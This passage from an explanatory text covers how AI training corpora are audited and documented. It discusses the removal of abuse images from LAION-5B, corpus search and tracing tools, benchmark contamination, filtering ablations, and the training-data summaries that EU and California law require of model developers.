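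In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched the LAION-5B dataset for child sexual abuse material. Thiel checked its images against *hashes*, short codes computed from abuse images that child-protection organizations had already identified. Some types of hash still match a slightly altered image. Thiel also used classifiers and looked for images similar to known ones. The search found many hundreds of known abuse images and new candidates that outside organizations then verified.

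LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023. In its notice, LAION (2023) said that it had developed "rigorous filters" for illegal content before the release. But according to 404 Media, LAION had earlier told a researcher on Discord that it had tried to remove such material, though there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

The corrected version came out more than eight months later. LAION's partners supplied over 16 million hashes, and LAION removed the 2,236 links that matched (LAION, 2024). It could do this without opening any illegal images because it already had a hash for every image in the dataset. It had computed these in early 2023 to stop people from secretly replacing the images behind the links. Archives keep checksums for much the same purpose.

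LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit on the number of links to suspected abuse images, since many of the links were probably dead. It is an upper limit only for images the partners already knew about, because hash lists cannot reveal an image that nobody has reported. The simplest hashes also miss a copy of a known image if a single pixel has changed. As a further precaution, LAION removed about 65 million other entries that had both a very high score from a classifier for unsafe images and suspicious words in the caption.

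Human Rights Watch (2024) found that the same dataset also included photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, which LAION had added without their families' knowledge. LAION removed links that the group had reported, but disputed whether all of them revealed private information.

Reissuing a dataset does not remove copies that people have already downloaded or change models that developers trained on the old version. LAION urged anyone with the old version to compare it with the new one and delete any entries missing from the new one, but it had no way to make them do so. Tens of millions of harmless entries were also missing, so the comparison would not point anyone to the illegal images.

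LAION also complained that it learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication. Thiel told Tech Policy Press that the work began in about September, so an earlier warning might have let LAION act sooner. Security researchers usually warn a company before publishing a flaw, and dataset auditors could do the same. For that to work, every dataset needs someone responsible for responding to such warnings.

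Audits of newer collections have found related problems. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports personal information in DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and considers whether developers who train on it take on legal duties. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes building an index to search the text corpus FineWeb for harmful content.

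### What a datasheet would have revealed

The creators could have reported some of these findings themselves. The table sorts them by who was in a position to know.

| Finding | Who could have known | Would the creators' datasheet have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl's selection and its bias towards English | The staff already knew | Yes |
| C4's use of a word list | The builders already knew | Yes, and they had published it |
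| Duplicates and empty files in BookCorpus | The creators, with a short program | Only if they had looked |
| Licence terms in BookCorpus | The creators, by opening a few books | Probably |
| Patents and benchmark text in C4 | The builders, by counting | Only if they had counted |
| Illegal images in LAION-5B | LAION, with hash lists from specialists | No, it would have described the filters |
| Harmless pages lost to C4's word list | The builders in part, by reading removed pages | Probably not |
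| The effect on African American English | People who know the variety | No |
| Fluent text in the wrong language | People who know the languages | No |

The creators could have found much of what the auditors found, but nobody had checked. A datasheet includes a question about errors and redundancies, but BookCorpus's creators could have truthfully answered that they knew of none, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that a third of the files were copies. The answer would have been far more useful if the creators had also stated what they checked and how. Even a statement that they had not looked for duplicates would have been enough to warn a careful reader.

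The last two rows are different because diligence alone would not have been enough for an English-speaking team. Such a team can ask for help before release, as BigScience did when native speakers set the filters for ROOTS. Otherwise, it depends on someone who knows the language to download the corpus and report the problems. The builders may then be able to turn the report into a routine check. Šuppa and colleagues published their rules so that anyone can run them on the next version of the Slovak corpus.

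### What audits cannot find out

An auditor can examine a corpus's contents but usually cannot recover why they were included. Bandy and Vincent could not determine who had collected BookCorpus, over what period, or whether anyone had kept the original files. The creators could have answered these questions in a few sentences.

An audit also does not show how a fault in the corpus affects a model. Dodge and colleagues put 294,000 loaded questions, each with a choice between two ethnic groups, to a model trained on C4. The model tended to favor Jewish people and to choose Arab people for negative answers. C4 had a similar slant. Of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The auditors acknowledge that this does not prove the text caused the model's bias. Testing that would require changing the text and retraining the model.

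Findings can also go out of date while the corpus stays the same. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma and found that more and more of them were restricting the use of their content for AI. A datasheet that described those permissions accurately on the day of release could be misleading a few years later.

Outside audits are limited most by access to the data. Baack notes that leading companies increasingly disclose nothing about their pretraining text, citing OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 as examples. Many closed models were probably trained on text from Common Crawl, so the audits offer some clues about them. But outsiders can't tell which pages a company's filters removed, whether it used a word list, or how much text it bought from publishers.

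This makes the published record lopsided. Nearly every fault described here was found in a corpus whose builders released the data or the means to recreate it, and were criticized as a result. A company that releases nothing avoids such criticism, whether its data are better or worse. Dodge and colleagues could measure what C4's word list removed because Google had published its scripts, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for GPT-4.

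## Measuring a corpus in place of asking its creator

People who reuse a corpus may have questions that its auditors didn't ask. A company that wants to draft doctors' notes might need to know how many pages mention insulin, which a datasheet is unlikely to cover. If the corpus is open, the company can count the pages itself.

Such counts also fill a gap in what builders publish. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues observe in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) that builders typically describe how they made a large corpus but do not document what it contains.

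### Counting what is there

Elazar and colleagues built tools for counting and searching, and applied them to ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. The counting program reads every document and keeps running totals, such as the number of documents from each website. Exact totals work when there are few possible values, but a corpus has far too many different ten-word phrases to list. The program therefore turns each phrase into a hash and counts the hashes. This saves memory but makes the counts slightly less accurate, because two phrases occasionally share a hash.

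Hashes also reveal copies, because identical documents have identical hashes. About half the documents in RedPajama, and in the English part of LAION-5B, had at least one exact copy in the same corpus. The released version of the Pile held 210.6 million documents but only about 136 million different texts. This helps explain why its datasheet gives a larger total than the sum of its sources, since that total almost certainly includes the documents that the builders repeated for training.

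C4 had no exact copies, but an unusual number of its documents were the same length. Many of these were near-copies, such as pages from a phone-lookup site that differed only in the number. In the Pile, almost 1% of documents were exactly 8,194 characters long because somebody had cut a set of mathematics exercises to that length. A reuser would probably never think to search for the near-copies or the cut exercises, but both stand out in a count of document lengths. Such counts are also useful to a corpus's builders. The Allen Institute's team used them to find bugs in an early version of Dolma's deduplication.

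To find personal information, Elazar and colleagues searched for text formatted like an email address or phone number. They then read 100 random matches of each kind from each corpus to see how many were genuine.

| Corpus | Email addresses (estimate) | Genuine, out of 100 | Phone numbers (estimate) | Genuine, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mC4, English part | 201 million | 92 | 4 billion | 66 |
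| RedPajama | 35.2 million | 100 | 70.2 million | 94 |
| The Pile | 19.8 million | 43 | 38 million | 65 |
| LAION-5B, English part | 636,000 | 94 | 1 million | 7 |

Only the manual check revealed that 93 of the 100 "phone numbers" from LAION's captions were something else. But the check covers only the matches, so it can't show how many email addresses the search missed, such as those written like "jo at example dot org" to avoid spam.

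### Finding a phrase in trillions of tokens

A program that reads the whole corpus for every question would be far too slow for a public search page. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoid this with a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow. Take the nine-word corpus "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran". Sorting its nine positions alphabetically gives this list:

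| Row | Starts at word | Text from there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the cat ran |
| 2 | 8 | cat ran |
| 3 | 2 | cat saw the dog and the cat ran |
| 4 | 5 | dog and the cat ran |
| 5 | 9 | ran |
| 6 | 3 | saw the dog and the cat ran |
| 7 | 7 | the cat ran |
| 8 | 1 | the cat saw the dog and the cat ran |
| 9 | 4 | the dog and the cat ran |

The array is only the middle column. To find "the cat", a program starts at row 5, which begins with "ran". The phrase comes later in the alphabet, so the program can ignore rows 1 to 5. It then tries row 7, which begins with the phrase. Sorting puts identical beginnings together, so any other occurrences must be next to that row. Row 8 matches, but rows 6 and 9 do not, so the phrase occurs twice, starting at words 7 and 1.

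Each comparison halves the number of rows left, so doubling the corpus adds only one step. With five trillion tokens, about 43 comparisons are enough to find the first matching row, and another 43 to find the last. The positions of those two rows give the number of occurrences, however many there are.

The index's main requirement is storage, at seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its place in the sorted list. The index for RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens took up 10 terabytes, and one large machine built it in about two days. Counting a phrase then took less than 20 milliseconds on average. Liu and colleagues indexed RedPajama, Dolma, the Pile and C4 and put a search page online, so anyone reusing these corpora can check them without owning such a machine.

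In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a compressed index that takes up 44% as much space as the text. They indexed 46 terabytes, including three complete Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025. The compression makes searches slower, and counting a 1,000-character passage in the largest corpus takes up to about 25 seconds.

### How much of the benchmarks is in the text

Xu and colleagues searched their index for questions from 24 benchmarks. They divided each question into overlapping 50-character stretches and flagged it if at least 80% of the stretches appeared somewhere in the corpus. For reading tests such as SQuAD, they looked for the passage instead of the question. The table shows the percentage of items flagged. DCLM-baseline is a large filtered corpus made from Common Crawl.

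| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | February 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In DCLM-baseline, about 85% of the flagged items appeared with the right answer, so a model could do well on them by memorizing the text. The SQuAD figures also differ greatly between two crawls made about a month apart. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so the difference probably depends on which Wikipedia pages, or copies of them, the crawler fetched. A builder who has checked one crawl therefore can't assume the result holds for the next.

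Exact search misses a question if someone has changed a word or added a comma. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) allows for such changes by also searching for words with similar meanings. The team tested 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks against FineWeb-Edu, a part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. Exact search flagged 338, and the looser search added 36, of which the team confirmed 29 as real overlaps by reading them. One mathematics question gave the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11. The corpus contained the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by the solution.

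The looser search increased the number of overlaps by less than a tenth, which suggests that exact search finds most questions that people have copied with small changes. This is weaker evidence about thoroughly reworded questions, because the tool compares single words and would not match "U.S." with "United States".

A writer who wants to know whether a corpus contains their work has a harder task. Olsen, Lison and colleagues (2026) explain in *FindMyText* that the text may appear on several sites, mixed with other material, and that extraction and cleaning may have changed it. Their program breaks a text into overlapping runs of four words, hashes each run, and keeps the smallest of every six consecutive hashes as a "fingerprint". Two texts that share nine words in a row will have at least one fingerprint in common. Unrelated texts may share a few by chance, so the program looks for at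 least five shared fingerprints in the same order and with nearly the same spacing.

The team tested this on 50.7 million web documents. They set the program to find 99% of the passages that were there, and practically everything it reported was correct. A simpler method that only counted shared fingerprints was correct 72% of the time. Software created the test passages by imitating the usual kinds of cleaning, so the program may do worse with a pipeline that changes text in other ways.

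### Tracing a model's answer to its training text

Whoever builds on a model often starts from something the model has written and wants to know where it came from. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares an answer from one of the Allen Institute's OLMo models with all of that model's training text. For the largest of these models, that is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. In one example, the model's answer includes the words "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool handles the answer in five steps:

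1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text. To do this, it looks up the rest of the answer from each token onwards. In the nine-word corpus, a search for "the cat sat" would end between rows 7 and 8, and the longest match must be with one of these neighbours. Here both share "the cat".
2. It keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long and contain rare words. The number it keeps equals 5% of the answer's tokens, or 23 stretches for an answer of 458 tokens. The sentence about the Space Needle is one of them.
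3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and removes repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the question and answer as a whole.

The user can then open a document, read the surrounding text and often follow a link to the original page. In tests, the first three steps, which account for most of the processing, took an average of 4.5 seconds. The documents are only moderately relevant. The language model GPT-4o rated the top document's relevance at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

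Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused or supports the model's answer. The model may have learned the date of the Space Needle from thousands of other pages that worded it differently. If ten pages had copied the same wrong date, the tool would display them the same way it displays pages with the correct one. Users can judge the documents the tool finds but shouldn't treat them as citations.

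Word-for-word matching also works badly for program code, because programmers often rename variables when they copy it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that each new name breaks the match. On renamed code longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results.

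The tool would work for any model whose provider still has the training text. A company could therefore offer it without publishing the whole corpus, although users would see extracts.

### Labels on every document

Searching helps someone who knows which words to look for. But a developer who wants clearly argued pages with little advertising can't find them by searching for a phrase, and needs a description of each document instead.

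*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes RedPajama-V2, a corpus of 113 billion documents in five languages from 84 Common Crawl snapshots. Most builders calculate a number for each page, delete the page if the number is too high or too low, and discard the number. Weber and colleagues kept the pages and published up to 46 such numbers, or *quality signals*, for each. These include the share of words in capitals, the amount of repetition, how closely the text resembles Wikipedia, and how many words are on the list that C4's builders used to remove pages.

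This lets the reuser, rather than the creator, judge whether the data is fit for use. The developer of a medical model can ignore the count of banned words, while the developer of a children's reading app can exclude every page that contains one. Either can change their mind later because the pages are still there. But they have to store up to 270 terabytes and work out which signals matter for their purpose.

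Weber and colleagues still made some of the choices themselves. They selected the languages and relied on Common Crawl's own plain-text extraction. They also published the signals for only about 50 trillion of the corpus's 124 trillion tokens, apparently leaving out the pages that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted least well. Anyone who wants to find good pages among those left out has to calculate the signals themselves.

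Most quality signals are simple calculations, such as the share of words in capitals, which may not matter but is unlikely to be wrong. Labels that a model predicts are less certain. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) introduces small language models trained to describe a document by 18 properties, including its type, intended audience, depth of reasoning, commercial bias and any personal information. One of these models produced just over three billion sets of labels for several well-known corpora, which would take roughly 31,000 hours on a single high-end GPU.

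The labels come with 8,000 words of instructions that define each property, list its permitted values and explain how to choose between them. These instructions are very close to a codebook, which web corpora seemed unable to have because their documents shared no variables. However, survey codebooks describe answers that people gave, whereas these values are a model's estimates.

Idahl and colleagues checked the estimates against labels from Gemini-3-Pro, a much larger Google model, on 3,000 documents. The overall agreement was 0.779, where 1 is perfect. This score combines three different measures of agreement, and no person supplied the right answers, so it does not mean that 77.9% of the labels are correct. Large commercial models also produced most of the labels used to train the small models. If all of these models underrate posts written in dialect, their labels will agree and still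 be wrong. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

The labels do reveal differences that a single quality score would hide. In German, the model rated 21.4% of documents from a collection of PDFs as excellent, but only 2.4% of those from FineWeb2. It also labeled some pages in the top quality grade of Nemotron-CC, another filtered version of Common Crawl, as marketing. Differences this large are probably real, even if the exact percentages are wrong.

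Errors in the labels carry over into everything that people select with them. Suppose a developer wants documents with deep reasoning, little commercial bias and no personal information. If each label correctly passes 90% of the documents that deserve it, and the errors are independent, then

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.73$$

so the developer loses more than a quarter of the suitable documents. These numbers are invented, and random losses of this size would do little harm to a large corpus. A consistent error is worse. If the labels underrate dialect, every corpus that developers select with them will contain too little of it, and comparing those corpora with one another won't reveal the problem.

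Each set of labels includes the identifier of its document, so other researchers can check the labels against the text or publish better ones. They cannot do this when a developer releases only the selected text. Anyone who reuses that text inherits the labeling errors and cannot tell that a model's labels were used to select it.

### Training models to compare corpora

Labels describe documents but don't show whether a model will learn more from documents with favorable labels. Idahl and colleagues have not yet tested this. The direct test is an *ablation*, in which researchers train otherwise identical models on versions of a corpus that differ in one choice.

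In 2023, Longpre and colleagues used this method to test intuitions that builders had rarely checked. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of C4 and the Pile that differed in age, filtering or sources. They then fine-tuned each model on the task they were testing, so that any consistent difference in the results would come from pretraining.

Models did worse on test material that was older or newer than their pretraining text, and extra training on the task did not fix this. The effect was stronger in larger models. Corpus documentation should therefore include the crawl date, which takes only one line to record.

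Removing text that a classifier rated as low quality improved the models' results on most tasks, even though it left less text to learn from, but it also made them produce more toxic language. Removing toxic text reduced the toxic language but worsened results on most tasks. One likely reason for this trade-off is that documents with high toxicity scores also tended to have higher quality scores, and books scored high on both. No single filter was best for every purpose, and Longpre and colleagues could not predict a filter's effect from the characteristics of the text it removed.

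Books and varied web pages were the most useful sources, often more useful than text chosen to match the task. The best models used every source available. This suggests that developers of medical models shouldn't train only on medical text, at least at this size.

FineWeb's builders later used ablations to choose their filters. According to Idahl and colleagues, they found that many common rules, including some of C4's, had little effect or did harm. FineWeb-Edu then matched the next-best open corpus on MMLU with about an eighth as much training text. That is a large gain, but MMLU consists of exam questions, and the filter favors pages on subjects such as history and science over those on business or travel. Yoneda and colleagues also found benchmark questions, including some from MMLU, in FineWeb-Edu. The gain therefore doesn't show that the filter would help a model that writes travel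 advice.

Weber and colleagues tested several corpora and filters in the same way, so their results can be compared. They trained models with 468 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The table gives the average benchmark score, adjusted for guessing, and the *perplexity* on Paloma, a collection of text from many kinds of sources. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. "Gopher rules" are filters that DeepMind developed for its model Gopher.

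| Training text | Benchmark score | Perplexity on Paloma |
|---|---|---|
| One crawl, unfiltered | 0.141 | 31.1 |
| One crawl, near-copies removed, C4 rules | 0.150 | 56.9 |
| One crawl, near-copies removed, Gopher rules | 0.160 | 34.5 |
| Nine crawls, near-copies removed, C4 rules | 0.128 | 54.2 |
| FineWeb | 0.146 | 33.6 |
| RefinedWeb | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The best choice depends on the measure. C4's rules improved the benchmark score on one crawl but made the model much worse at predicting varied text. The unfiltered crawl had the best perplexity, probably because it covered the widest range of writing. C4's rules also produced a lower benchmark score on nine crawls than on one, although the perplexity was slightly better. FineWeb, whose builders chose its filters with ablations, scored only slightly above the unfiltered crawl on Weber and colleagues' benchmarks. Differences of a few thousandths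 could be chance, but the gaps in perplexity are too large to dismiss.

Small models are a reasonable guide to larger ones in some respects. When Weber and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, RefinedWeb again came first, and the full Gopher rules again did better than a partial version. But Yu and colleagues found that the advantage of FineWeb's rules disappeared in their largest model, which had to be trained on the filtered text many times over. A builder should therefore report model size and the amount of text with each result.

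Recent experiments suggest that better processing still helps. Zhao and colleagues reported relative gains of over 2% on several of the five corpora that their model edited. A 2% relative gain would raise a score of 40 to 40.8. Some much larger claims come from less controlled comparisons. Idahl and colleagues cite Olmo 3 as having matched Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with about a sixth as many training tokens, and credit careful data curation. But the two models differed in more than their data, so curation may explain only part of the reduction in tokens.

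### Whether measurement can replace documentation

There are good reasons to trust measurements over a creator's account. The Pile's datasheet gives "not applicable" as the answer to whether individuals can be identified, but a search finds millions of email addresses. Measurements also don't depend on anyone's memory, and reusers can make new ones long after the creators have stopped working on the corpus.

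However, a search covers only the text that is there. Suppose the company that drafts doctors' notes finds just 300 pages about a rare disease. Few people may have written about it, the crawler may have missed their pages, or a filter may have deleted them. If a filter deleted them, the company can change the filter, but otherwise it needs to find more text. It could also search the original crawl and compare the two counts, if somebody has indexed that crawl and the builder has stated which crawl the corpus came from. The comparison still wouldn't cover pages the crawler never fetched.

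A measurement doesn't reveal the builder's reasons. A count of licences in ROOTS would show that all its programs from GitHub were GPL, but not that a bug caused this.

A corpus can be hard to recreate when its builder publishes neither the data nor enough detail about it. For the first version of RedPajama, Weber and colleagues tried to recreate the training text of Meta's first LLaMA model from descriptions of about a paragraph per source. The descriptions left out which Common Crawl snapshots Meta had used and the details of its quality classifier, so the team had to guess. Their seven-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 points below Meta's on a standard set of tests. They suspect that differences in the data were part of the reason, but they also had to use older hardware that limited how they could train. They could not separate the two causes without Meta's corpus.

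Terms of use are also difficult to measure. A search can find copyright notices, as it did in BookCorpus, but a page without a notice isn't necessarily free to use. The extraction program may have removed a footer that contained the notice. Agreements between a builder and a publisher don't appear in the text.

Measurements need documentation of their own. Elazar and colleagues also searched for benchmark data, and found that RedPajama contained every test item from the COPA benchmark. They counted an item if all parts of the question appeared anywhere in the same document, whereas Xu and colleagues looked for long stretches of exact text. Readers need to know this before comparing the two sets of percentages, just as an economist needs to check the wording of the questions before comparing two surveys.

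Training experiments have a similar limit, because they show only what helps on the chosen tests. Weber and colleagues selected benchmarks on which small models give clear results, since many tasks are too hard for models of that size. Writing an accurate summary of a long consultation is probably one of those tasks. The company could train a larger model on each corpus and have doctors check the notes, but few companies could afford to do that for every filter. It would more likely choose a model with good average scores, then test that model's notes. If the notes were poor, the company would still not know whether the corpus was the cause.

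## What developers disclose when the law requires it

The companies behind the most widely used models mostly keep their corpora closed. Outsiders can't count the pages that mention insulin, for example, and have to rely on what the developer chooses to write. The European Union and California now require developers to publish a summary of their training data. These summaries show what developers disclose when they have to document data that readers can't inspect.

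### The European Union's template

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including developers of open models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025, provides the form for this summary.

The form has three parts. The first covers general information, such as the languages in the data and the latest date of collection. For the amount of text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Olmo 3's corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens would go in the same box as a corpus of 5.9 billion.

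The second part lists the sources of the data, in more detail for some than for others.

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether any agreements exist, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already public, otherwise a general description |
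| Sites crawled by or for the developer | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and a list of domain names |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |

The list of domain names must include the top 10% by amount of content. Small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. A large developer that took text from ten million domains would have to name a million of them, but not state how much came from each. The scope of this requirement confused some people, according to MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

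A list like this would have shown that patent sites were among C4's biggest sources, but it covers only sites that the developer crawled itself or had someone crawl on its behalf. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that uses it has to name it and describe in general terms how it chose which parts to use, but doesn't have to list any domains. Common Crawl estimates that it supplies most of the training text for nearly all large language models. If that is right, the domain lists may leave out most of the web pages that models learn from.

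The third part covers data processing, but only how the developer respected site owners' objections to data mining and removed illegal content. The form explicitly excludes "data selection practices", such as filters meant to make the model more capable. The food survey's team could complete this form without mentioning the 40 households it deleted.

The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025. If they can't recover some of the information about an older model without disproportionate effort, they must state what is missing and justify the gap.

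### The first five summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the form into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gave its name and whether it gave contact details. An evaluator marks each one as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and important items count for more. The results produce a transparency score, based on how clear, complete, consistent and correct the answers are, and a usefulness score, based on how easily people can find and understand them.

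In January 2026 the team searched for summaries to assess. It looked first at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none, but it found four from smaller developers and a "Data Summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4. The Phi-4 document followed a similar structure, though Microsoft had not described it as the legally required summary. The table gives the transparency scores for each section as percentages.

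| Section | SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | Bielik (SpeakLeash) | Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document itself | 69 | 87 | 89 | 70 | 87 |
| General information | 74 | 75 | 87 | 70 | 71 |
| Public datasets | 96 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 4 |
| Private datasets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 54 |
| Crawled sites | 100 | 100 | 84 | 100 | 0 |
| User data | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
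| Synthetic and other data | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 9 |
| Data processing | 92 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 52 |
| Overall transparency | 82.5 | 92.9 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 33.3 |
| Overall usefulness | 86.0 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 94.7 | 24.5 |

The scores measure how well a developer completed the form, not how much the form reveals, so many of the perfect scores mean less than they seem to. When a developer answers "no" to a question, the follow-up checks no longer apply, so that answer alone can earn 100%. Bria AI reported training only on licensed data, for which the form requires very little detail. Its summary got an A for usefulness, although a reader would learn little from it about what the model was trained on.

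The low scores are easier to interpret. When asked about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The section on user data was missing.

Bielik's summary lost marks for sending readers to other papers for details of its public datasets. But its developer, SpeakLeash, used an optional field to explain that the data came from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources, and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A Polish law firm choosing a model would find this more useful than most of the compulsory answers. The firm would still know little about the rest of the training text, because Bielik is a modified Mistral model. A developer that modifies a model only has to describe the data it added, and the team had found no summary from Mistral.

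One person scored each summary and another checked the scores, which is a weaker test than having two people score it independently. The overall scores also don't match the team's description of how it calculated them. For example, Apertus's eight transparency scores average 95.2, but its overall score is 92.9. Sections with more checks may have counted for more. Such weighting wouldn't change the main result that small developers could complete the form well while the largest had not published one.

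### What the largest developers have published since

The large developers were slow to comply. OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published summaries in March 2026, when the team described its findings in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article for Tech Policy Press. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data with their other documentation.

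By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website where the same team publishes its assessments, listed 80 summaries, including at least one from each of the six large developers whose summaries the team had first looked for. The threat of fines probably helped, although the site doesn't record when each summary appeared. The team also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which it could find none, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

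None of the six received a grade above C+ for either transparency or usefulness. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. Only Pleias, which built its Common Corpus from sources that were already catalogued, received an A+ for both.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what a C+ can mean. OpenAI completed it on 2 September 2026, the day before it released the model in the EU. The form requires a list of domain names, but OpenAI named none and gave only kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". OpenAI might defend this by citing the Commission's notice, which describes the list as a summary "in a summarised narrative form", but the form itself clearly calls for names and even suggests supplying them as a downloadable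 file.

Other answers need careful reading. When asked whether it had licensed data from rights holders, OpenAI ticked a box marked "Other", which is not on the Commission's form, instead of "yes" or "no", and explained that its partnerships may include access to private archives. When asked whether it had trained on people's interactions, it answered "no" for the model itself but "yes" for its other products, and named ChatGPT. The "no" may be literally true, since the public could not use GPT-6 Astra before its release, but a ChatGPT user who read only that answer would get the wrong impression.

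In August 2026 the Commission requested information from more than 30 AI companies about how they comply with EU copyright rules, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of these companies had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. A company that fails to answer a formal request risks a fine. The Commission's more recent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone over a summary yet, so developers still don't know how vague a summary can be before it breaks the law.

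### California's law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. It requires a "high-level summary" on 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any personal information or copyrighted material, and the dates of collection (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

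Some of the topics are closer to a datasheet than anything on the EU's form is. Developers must explain what the data do for the system, and whether and why they cleaned or processed the data. The food survey's team would have to mention its deletions here. But the law doesn't specify how much detail is enough, and it has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

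OpenAI's statement groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, so a reader can't tell how the data differ between models. xAI also names only broad groups. Orr (2026) notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright holders can't tell from OpenAI's statement whether their work is included.

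A developer's disclosures under the two laws can appear to conflict. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data around 2018. In the EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, it gave the collection period for crawled data as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so the 2013 date may refer to archives that someone else collected. A curator would ask which date is right, but an ordinary reader cannot find out.

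xAI has challenged the California law in court. It argues that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, that forced disclosure of trade secrets would amount to an unconstitutional taking of its property, and that the requirements are too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. The law remains in force in the meantime.

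### What a summary tells someone choosing a model

The EU designed its summary mainly to help people exercise their legal rights. A photographer, for example, wants to know whether a developer copied a particular website, so a list of domains is more useful to them than an explanation of the filters. The European Commission also hopes that summaries will help companies that build on a model assess how diverse its data are. But developers have to report demographic and regional characteristics only if the information is relevant, readily available and practicable to provide.

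The company that drafts doctors' notes could use GPT-6 Astra's summary to answer a few of its questions.

| Subject | OpenAI's answer | What the company could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | Nothing about how much is medical |
| Latest data | Some from as late as 6 August 2026 | The model may know about recent drugs |
| Languages | "Strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of EU languages | English is a safer choice than, say, Latvian |
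| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, with no link or crawl dates | The model learned partly from general web pages |
| Synthetic data | Generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other, unnamed models | Mistakes those models make may recur |
| Removal of illegal content | Methods that "may include" keyword rules and classifiers | A keyword rule may have removed medical pages, as C4's did |

Most of these answers help the company decide what to test. For example, it could check whether the model knows about a drug approved in July 2026, or compare the model's notes in English and Latvian. But the answers give little reason to choose GPT-6 Astra over another large model, because a competitor could truthfully give almost the same answers.

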